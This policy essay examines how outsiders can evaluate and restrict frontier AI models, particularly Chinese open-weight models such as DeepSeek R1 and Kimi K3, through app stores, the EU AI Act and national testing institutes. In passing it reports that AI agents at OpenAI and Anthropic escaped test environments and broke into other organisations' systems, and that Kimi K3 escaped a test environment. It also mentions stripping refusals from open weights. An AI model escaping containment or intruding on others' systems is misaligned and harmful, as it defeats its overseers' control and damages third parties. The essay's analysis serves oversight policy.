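Model hubs can act as gatekeepers for open weights. Most people outside China who download weights get them from Hugging Face, the largest hub for sharing models. A hub can take a model down, and Hugging Face already lets developers require users to request access before downloading. It could also hold back a very capable model until outsiders had tested it.

This would work only if the developer accepted the wait. Moonshot could have published Kimi K3's weights on its own website or on ModelScope, a Chinese hub run by Alibaba. The Chinese hospitals that ran private copies of R1 could easily have done without an American website. A hub can still slow casual downloads and warn people, for example by showing on a model's page whether anyone outside the company has tested the model's safeguards.

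Cloud providers are better gatekeepers than app stores for the largest models, because few people own the chips needed to run them. Providers control which models they offer in their catalogues. Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue less than two weeks after the model's release and said it had red-teamed the model first, so a cloud company can test a model quickly itself. If the big providers agreed to wait for a published evaluation, most businesses would probably wait too.

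Cloud providers have a harder time checking customers who rent a bare machine, because they would have to inspect the customer's files to find out which model is running. Hospitals and banks would have good reasons to refuse. Attackers can also rent from a less careful provider, steal access to someone else's account, or use a smaller model on their own computer. Cloud checks therefore work best on law-abiding companies, most of which wouldn't misuse a model.

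### Requiring proof of an outside evaluation

An app store could require proof that outsiders have tested an AI app's model before listing or promoting the app. Apple already asks for outside proof in other fields, where other organisations do the difficult checking and Apple reviews the paperwork. A drug dosage calculator must come from an approved body such as a hospital or university, or have approval from a medicines regulator. Apps that run health studies on people need approval from an independent ethics board and must show proof of it on request. Gambling apps need licences.

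Supporters of such a rule could borrow two arguments from the disputes above, though neither the senators nor Kamp proposed such a rule. The senators went to Apple and Google because the two companies could immediately cut off an app for most phone users. Apple had demanded changes, rejected updates and approved a new version of Grok before Ofcom had finished its investigation. Kamp's argument is that DeepSeek could ignore a regulator in Berlin but needed the stores to get its app onto German phones.

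One objection is that Apple and Google would be setting conditions for their competitors. Google makes Gemini, and Apple has Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that was to rely partly on Gemini, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. Siri AI comes with the phone's operating system and needs no store listing, so a rule about listings would delay ChatGPT and DeepSeek but not Apple's own assistant. Politicians already worry about this kind of advantage. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Klobuchar reintroduced a bill against large platforms favouring their own products, according to the MacRumors page for *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

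The stores also lack expertise in testing models, and their record with simpler problems is poor. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found that searching for "nudify" in either store still led to apps that undress people in photos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). A store that can't catch apps this easy to find shouldn't be judging whether a model could help make a virus. Under this proposal an outside evaluator would make that judgment, but the store would still have to decide which evaluators to trust, and the field has no agreed standards yet.

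Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review, says in posts that Tsai quotes that he kept the rules vague on purpose, so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. He now thinks the vagueness has become "a trap", because Apple can close a developer's account without saying which app broke the rules or how. An equally vague demand for "adequate" testing would give Apple one more reason to reject an app without explanation. Governments could also use the demand to get apps they dislike removed. The senators' complaint about the immigration apps suggests that the stores give in to official pressure, and a missing safety test would give the stores an excuse to do so.

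The details of the rule could address some of these objections. Thousands of apps share a few models, so the proof should apply to a model version and cover every app that uses it. Small developers would then not have to pay for their own tests, but each new version would need new proof. The store would have to publish its list of accepted evaluators and hold its own company's models to the same standard.

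CAISI is too small to test every new model before it reaches a store. Instead, the stores could list an app immediately and, once it became popular, allow 20 business days for an outside evaluation to appear. If none did, they would stop new downloads until one was published. DeepSeek's app reached the top of the American chart on 27 January 2025, so its deadline would have been 24 February, seven months before the US government published its evaluation. Evaluators could have met that deadline without the company's help because DeepSeek's weights were public. Stopping new downloads is milder than removing an app from people's phones, and South Korea's suspension had already shown that it was practical.

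Refusing to promote an untested app would be weaker still. DeepSeek spread through press coverage and word of mouth, so leaving it out of the featured apps would have made little difference. Removing it from the charts might have slowed it a little, since people tend to download the apps at the top.

A deadline for outside safety evaluation wouldn't have prevented the abuse of Grok, which peaked within days, and it wouldn't stop anyone who downloads a model's weights to attack a power grid. It would also require Apple and Google to block downloads of very popular apps if the developers missed the deadline. Apple left Grok in its store despite clear violations, demands from three senators to remove it, and worldwide outrage.

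## When the developer is abroad and does not take part

Apple and Google have some power over foreign developers because their stores are the easiest way to get an app onto most phones. Regulators and evaluators usually have less to bargain with. A developer that does not take part gives outside evaluators no early access or information. If it also has no office in a country where people use its models, the authorities there may struggle even to deliver a letter to it.

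### Four situations

Some developers decline to take part, and several of the clearest examples are American. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Google published its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could use the model, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

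Other developers don't answer, which is hard to document because regulators rarely announce that they received no reply. On 29 January 2025, Ireland's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that there was still no public information about the outcome a year later. DeepSeek may have replied privately. If it didn't, it may not have had time, since it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was getting letters from a dozen countries.

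A developer without a legal presence in a country may still cooperate. DeepSeek had no representative in South Korea when it launched there, so the privacy regulator had to contact it by email. The company replied, admitted it hadn't considered Korean law, and made the changes that let its app return to the stores.

A developer may cooperate at home but not abroad. Chinese companies submit their chatbots to their own government's tests but publish few safety results. The US government can also discourage American companies from cooperating abroad, as when the Trump administration reportedly asked them not to share unreleased models with UK AISI. The US order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 also cut off European users, and the European Commission responded that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe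 not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

How to get a developer to take part depends on why it hasn't. A developer that can't keep up with its correspondence might respond to a single joint request from several governments, but one that has refused needs a reason to change its mind. If the developer's own government is the obstacle, only another government is likely to resolve the problem.

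### What testers can learn anyway

Evaluators can do a lot without permission, especially if the weights are public.

| What testers want to know | With open weights | With only a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Yes, including after further training | Partly, since a refusal can look like inability |
| How well its built-in refusals work | Yes | Only in combination with the service's filters |
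| How easily someone could remove them | Yes, by removing them | No |
| What happens inside the model | Yes, as far as current methods allow | No |
| What the company's monitoring catches | No | Very little |
| What the training data contained | Only by inference | Only by inference |

A hosted service also leaves the developer in control of the test. The developer can limit the number of requests, close the testers' accounts or change the model during the test. Testers who run their own copy of the model avoid these problems.

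Developers often keep a version of a model without refusal training, which is the best version for measuring dangerous abilities. Testers can't get that version of a closed model unless the developer provides it. If the weights are open, they can approximate it by removing the refusals, though this may slightly damage the model and make it look weaker than it is.

Training data stays hidden even when outsiders can test the model. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike could measure this without DeepSeek's help, but the result doesn't show whether someone intended the effect or it was an accidental result of training the model to avoid those topics. DeepSeek's training records might settle the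 question.

Monitoring is just as hard to see from outside. A tester can find out that a service answers a dangerous question, but not whether an employee then reads the conversation and closes the account. Outsiders also cannot know how many real users have tried something similar.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

If a developer does not cooperate voluntarily, a government can try to compel it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in the West to try this with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, the day after the app topped the American chart, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, whether it stored the data in China and what it used to train its models.

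DeepSeek replied the next day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in. EU law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante rejected DeepSeek's argument.

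On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations. DeepSeek had not properly answered the authority's questions. Its privacy policy was incomplete, was only in English, and did not give a clear legal basis for each use of personal data. The company stored data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU.

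The Garante had the better legal argument, but it had sent its order to two companies in China. A year later the order was still in force, and DeepSeek hadn't satisfied the authority. By contrast, when the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI made changes and was back in Italy within weeks. OpenAI had more lawyers and probably had more to lose in Europe.

DeepSeek did make some concessions. Two weeks after the order, it added a section on European users to its privacy policy. It also cooperated with a different Italian authority, the AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law. In June 2025 the AGCM began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could make things up. The case ended with binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat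 window and to invest in reducing false answers, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). It had 90 days to carry out the commitments, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*.

DeepSeek told one Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy, and within a year it promised another that it would translate its warnings into Italian. The warnings were easy to provide, and the AGCM closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. Getting the company to hand over training records would have been much harder. Neither case required DeepSeek to let anyone test its models for dangerous abilities, and data protection and consumer law aren't designed to require such tests.

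### Representatives, device bans and network blocks

EU data protection law requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative inside the EU whom regulators and users can contact. DeepSeek ignored this duty for months. On 21 May 2025 Greece's data protection authority ordered it to comply, and a week later DeepSeek appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna.

Christakis and Raj take this as evidence that regulators should make narrow demands that a company has either met or not. That seems right, but hiring a representative is also one of the easiest things a regulator can ask a company to do. It gives the regulator someone to contact, but may not get the company to comply with other demands. DeepSeek still hadn't met the Berlin regulator's demands about data transfers a month after appointing its representative.

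Governments can ban a product from their own devices without the developer's cooperation. Belgium, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Australia, Taiwan and others did this with DeepSeek. The Czech cybersecurity agency went further and issued a warning that legally required operators of critical infrastructure to assess the risk and take countermeasures. But these bans protect only a small share of the population and produce no new information about the model. Most came within weeks of DeepSeek's launch, so they were based mainly on concerns about Chinese law and data storage.

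Procurement rules could require outside testing of the model in any product a government buys, which would give a company that wanted the contract a reason to cooperate. This requirement would do little to persuade DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free and whose weights anyone can download.

A government can also order internet providers to block a website or API, as Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily did with Grok. China blocks foreign websites on a large scale, so a willing state can clearly do this. Determined users can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Copies of the weights and other companies' services would still work, as they would after removal from an app store. A block might also make outside testing harder if researchers in the country needed special permission to reach the service.

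It is hard to say how much these measures reduced DeepSeek's use. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft's estimates that its market share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, while use in Europe and North America stayed low. They credit Western regulators with part of the difference. However, Europeans and Americans could easily use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, while American services face restrictions in Belarus and Russia. DeepSeek also came preinstalled on some Chinese phones. Its Western share might therefore have been low even if regulators had issued no orders.

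### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves, so it comes closer to compulsory evaluation than data protection law does. It applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, regardless of where the companies are based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. DeepSeek's argument that it hadn't entered the market would probably fail under the Act too, if its website were open to Europeans.

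Before putting a model on the EU market, a foreign developer must appoint a representative there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers the Commission's questions and cooperates with the authorities. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office why. The resignation gives the AI Office an early warning but also leaves it without a local contact when it needs one.

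The Act makes an exception for open-source models. Under *Article 54*, the developer needs no representative if the licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights and information about its design and use are public. The exception doesn't apply to models that present "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model presents such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models to this category.

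A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold at 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3's total.

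R1 was therefore probably eligible for the exception, but K3.1 Pro probably isn't. Kimi K3's licence may be another obstacle for Moonshot. Just Security reports that companies selling access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. A licence with that condition is arguably not free and open-source, even if the weights are easy to download.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

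The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now take several steps:

1. It can ask a developer for documents and other information.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
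4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of member states before evaluating a model. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

The detailed rules provide much stronger powers than evaluators have obtained by asking. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case, if it has initial evidence of a violation.

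When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protection is sensible, but it could count against evaluators such as Apollo and METR, which know the most about frontier models partly because they work with the companies. Christoph warns that qualified evaluators are already few and that the AI Office unit responsible for the most powerful models is small. He cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

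The powers also don't cover every model yet. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That includes R1, which came out in January 2025, more than two and a half years before the Commission can act on it. The Commission can already act on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

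Suppose Moonshot ignored a request about K3. The Commission could still start testing, because it could download the weights itself. It could fine Moonshot, but might have trouble collecting the money from a company with no funds or property in the EU. It could also demand that Moonshot withdraw the model, but copies people had already downloaded would remain. The powers to demand access and withdrawal are therefore most useful for closed models.

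Even so, Moonshot might prefer to answer. It wants paying customers and plans to sell shares to the public. An unresolved case in Europe could put off both customers and investors. A developer with no such plans would have less reason to answer.

The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, didn't name the recipients, but later described them as providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, among other things, so the Commission may at least learn which developers use outside testers.

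### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first known dispute over these powers involves two developers that do work with evaluators. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

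On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

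The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover the incidents because they happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

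Much may depend on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, the words "before they are placed on the market" give it little protection. If the model had never been released, the lawyers' reading is more natural. The Commission could still argue that a company that can't contain its test models is also managing the risks of its released models badly, but it would need evidence about those released models.

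A research exemption makes sense because a university shouldn't need the Commission's approval for every experimental model, and a developer has to run dangerous-looking tests to find out what its model can do. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers does the same damage whether or not its model is on sale.

The answer also affects evaluation before release. If the exemption covers everything a company does with an unreleased model, the Commission may have to wait until launch to demand access. Foreign developers that refuse early access could keep refusing until then, and the evaluation lag could start to shrink only after the public had the model.

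### China's filing and testing rules

Chinese developers that share nothing with foreign evaluators may still have given their own government a good deal of information. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

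A technical standard from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, described the tests in detail. The provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions about 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. On a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything. The provider also had to check at least 4,000 random items from its training data by hand, and at least 96% of them had to be acceptable.

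Foreign evaluators would very much like to see the check of training data, but the regulator publishes only the names of services that have completed the process, without their scores or answers.

The scores wouldn't cover most of what they want to know anyway. The standard's 31 risks didn't include the ability to hack into computers, and it didn't test whether an agent would obey malicious instructions in an email. The two sides also want opposite results on politics. For example, repeating the Chinese government's position on Taiwan helps a chatbot pass in China but counts against it in CAISI's censorship tests.

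The filing process also examines a service, which can have keyword filters that the downloadable weights lack. A model might pass with those filters and behave quite differently when someone abroad runs it without them. Foreign testers still know from the rules that the developer has a set of test questions, records of its training data and staff who can run an evaluation. A Chinese company that publishes no safety results has probably still done some testing.

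### Cooperation among national institutes

A government that can't get information from a foreign developer may be able to get it from another government. The United States, Britain and eight others share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China.

The British and American institutes went beyond sharing methods when they tested Kimi K3 together and published one result. According to Just Security, this was also the first time UK AISI had published a separate assessment of a Chinese model. The article proposes making such joint assessments routine and inviting evaluators from other countries, such as India, Poland and Taiwan. Small countries would then get results they couldn't afford to produce themselves, and models would be tested in more languages. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example,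 found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, which an American tester might easily have missed.

Joint testing also has a weakness, because it depends on allied governments that compete with each other. They may find it easier to cooperate on Chinese models than on each other's. Only two months after the K3 assessment, the US government reportedly asked for new American models to be kept from the British.

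According to Clark in *Import AI 465*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the US government to create a standards body for testing frontier models. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the tests could later become compulsory. Hassabis hopes this would lead to shared international standards. However, an American body couldn't compel a Chinese developer to take part, and China may not want to adopt standards written by its main rival.

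China has its own plan, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping promoted in Shanghai in July 2026. He promised cooperation with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and called for AI to remain under human control. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) sees WAICO mainly as a way to counterbalance the United States in setting global norms.

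WAICO could still be useful for evaluation if its members agreed to exchange test results, or if China used it to publish some of what the Chinese regulator already knows. Many likely members use Chinese models heavily and can't afford large testing institutes. But an organisation led by China would have the same conflict of interest over DeepSeek as the US government's testing centre has over OpenAI. Results would be more convincing if institutes on both sides could repeat each other's tests, which open weights make possible.

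### Testing and restricting Chinese models

The Just Security article proposes a three-step US policy that goes beyond testing. First, the government would test Chinese models and publish the results. NIST would then write standards for trustworthy models, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary. The standards would begin as voluntary guidance, but cloud companies and government buyers could require them in their contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department could use the test results to stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending data to Chinese APIs.

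The department has used this authority before. In June 2024 it banned the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it restricted a category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. The department could take the first approach with a developer such as Moonshot, and the second with particular uses of any Chinese model.

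The author accepts that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded, and argues that one without published evidence would look arbitrary. Hosting companies are a better target. Microsoft said it had tested R1 before offering it, but now says it hasn't evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models. A standard could push companies like Microsoft to resume those tests or pay someone else to run them.

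Chatham House argues that the debate focuses too much on who may use AI and too little on what the models do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built by an American company and ran in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese models wouldn't have stopped them. A ban would also hurt small companies that can't afford the best American models. Chatham House cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and advises Britain not to copy any American ban.

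The proposal could also discourage the cooperation it needs. The same article calls for tighter export controls and sanctions to "degrade" China's AI developers, and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing the tests. A company that expects punishment whatever its score has little reason to take part. Getting developers to cooperate would require a reward for passing, such as permission for American cloud companies to host the model. The standards would also have to apply to American models in practice, as the article says they should.

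Restrictions might still be justified for a few uses, such as power stations or military software, even if they discouraged cooperation. A government doesn't need to give every foreign company a chance to prove itself before deciding which models to use in military systems.

### Whether findings change a developer's behaviour

Published findings might influence a developer that cannot be legally compelled to act. DeepSeek closed its exposed database after Wiz warned it, so a foreign developer will sometimes fix an embarrassing problem voluntarily. That repair took little time or money. Changing how a model is trained is a bigger concession, especially if it makes the model less capable.

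Moonshot made such a change with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released exactly three months after the British and American assessment of K3. The company removed cybersecurity material from parts of the training process but kept general programming tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

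If the scores are treated as success rates, the change cut the odds of success by a little more than half. But The Next Web reported that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, the model that had worried the two governments, had scored only 33%. Even after the cut, K3.1 Pro's odds of success were almost nine times its predecessor's. Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one.

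The timing fits the idea that the assessment influenced Moonshot, but so do several other explanations:

- Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have reached this view because its own tests showed how good the new model was becoming.
- It was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, after a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion. Investors would not welcome news that criminals were using its model.
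- American officials had accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 and using restricted chips, and the US Treasury had threatened sanctions for such copying.
- K3 escaped from a test environment in August, which may have alarmed the company more than a government report.

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026. Four weeks later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was more than twice as good at developing attack code. This is weak evidence against the idea that published findings restrain developers, because Z.ai had probably done most of the training before the report appeared. Moonshot had much longer to react, so the two cases are only roughly comparable.

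A statement from Moonshot that the assessment led to the change would be better evidence, as would records showing that the company made the decision soon after reading the assessment. It would also help to know whether developers whose models had been assessed were more likely to remove hacking material than similar developers whose models hadn't. For now, the assessment is a plausible contributing cause, but no public evidence separates its effect from those of other possible causes.

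Outsiders can check part of Moonshot's account because the company published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. They can measure the model's hacking ability with their own tests, then train the model on hacking material and see how much of the ability comes back. The second test matters because an attacker could do the same. Outsiders can't check the 90.5% figure because Moonshot hasn't released the version without the change.
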